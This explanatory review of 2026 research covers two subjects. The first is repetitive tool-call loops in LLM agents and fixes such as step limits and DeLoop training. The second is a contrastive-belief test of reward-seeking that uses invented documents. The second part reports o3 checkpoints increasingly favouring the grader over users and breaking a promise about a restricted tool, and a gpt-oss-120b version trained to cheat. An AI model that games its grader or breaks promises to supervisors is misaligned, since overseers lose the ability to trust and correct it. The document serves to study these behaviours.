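These agents' weights are fixed, so reward can't strengthen a repeated call. Satiation, which makes a rewarding act less rewarding with repetition, would have to act during training, and it may not help even there, because a call that fails usually earns nothing the first time. If the agent repeats the call because it has lost the record or is continuing a pattern in its text, reducing the reward will not change that. Training may still cause some repetition. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier project, RAGEN, in which reinforcement learning over many turns could trap agents in repetitive reasoning.

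Software around the model can stop the repetition whatever its cause. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists limits on turns, time, retries and spending, and notes that common agent frameworks already provide them. These limits work only if they cover the loop the agent is in. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests capping the number of steps, for example at 50, and checking for identical calls and lack of progress. Its formal rule reports a loop whenever the same call appears twice within a set number of steps, so it would also flag an agent that sensibly rereads a file after editing it. Chen and colleagues' definition would not flag this, because the second read returns a different result.

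An agent that is stopped from looping still has to find something else to do. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. In 71.3 per cent of tasks, the model still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the blocker. The table compares the blocker with changes to training, all for Qwen3-8B on CodeGym.

| Setting | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
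|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Summaries | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Summaries and a blocker | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Summaries, GRPO with a penalty for repeats | 15.0% | 24.7% | – |
| Summaries, trained with DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| Summaries, DeLoop with examples from other tasks | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

DeLoop collects pairs of actions from the agent's own runs. Each pair contains the repeated call and the first later action that broke the loop, such as marking the server as visited. Training makes the loop-breaking action more likely than the repeated call in the situation where the loop occurred. Training only on the loop-breaking actions left loops in 37.7 per cent of runs, so the contrast with the repeated call mattered.

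Training can therefore remove much of the repetition if it directly penalises repeated calls. It mainly reduced the number of steps the 8-billion-parameter model took, and the share of tasks solved hardly changed until the researchers added examples from other tasks. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 44.8 per cent of tasks after training on its own loops, up from 37.7 per cent. Step limits remain useful as a backstop because even the trained agents sometimes looped.

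### One source, or whatever earns reward

A model that kept mentioning goblins in answers where this earned no reward had learned a particular habit. Training might instead teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Both can produce the same behavior during training, but if the model came to believe that the grader rewarded something else, a reward-seeking model should change its behavior, while one with a fixed habit should not.

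Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, built a test on this difference. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and memos. For one copy, the documents reported that the grader preferred one way of writing code and that users preferred another. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. If f is one of the two styles, the measure is

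The difference is the rate of f when the grader prefers it and users do not, minus the rate of f when users prefer it and the grader does not.

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader over the user. The method sets their preferences against each other because a model told only that graders like a style might infer that users like it too. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please one known party, and it identified the right party each time on a set of short programming tasks.

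They then applied it to checkpoints (saved copies) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints favored the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership more than earlier ones did. Preferences that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

Another test made the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then gave it a task that required the tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leadership that wanted the task completed.

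| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later checkpoint was therefore more honest than the earlier one under one belief and less honest under the other. A developer who saw only the 9 per cent figure could mistake the later checkpoint for a model that valued keeping promises. The earlier checkpoint's results are harder to interpret because both sets of documents made it break far fewer promises than before, probably by making honesty more prominent. The strength of the trend also varied between coding tests, and the checkpoints were not the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

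Reward exploitation alone does not show what kind of learning took place. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, which it may have learned as a narrow trick without representing a grader. However, when the researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

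One theory is that the variety of training tasks determines whether a model learns task-specific tricks or reward-seeking, a general policy of working out what the grader wants. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 episodes of one task. A trick that works on that task and reward-seeking can each earn reward in all 10,000. If the episodes are instead split evenly across 100 tasks, each trick can earn reward in only 100 episodes, while reward-seeking can still earn it in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even when it starts out very rare.

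*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several models and training methods. It too predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. Adding tasks to stop a model relying on one trick could therefore encourage it to seek reward more generally. The o3 results fit a rise in reward-seeking with more training, but they come from successive checkpoints of a single run and do not isolate the effect of variety.
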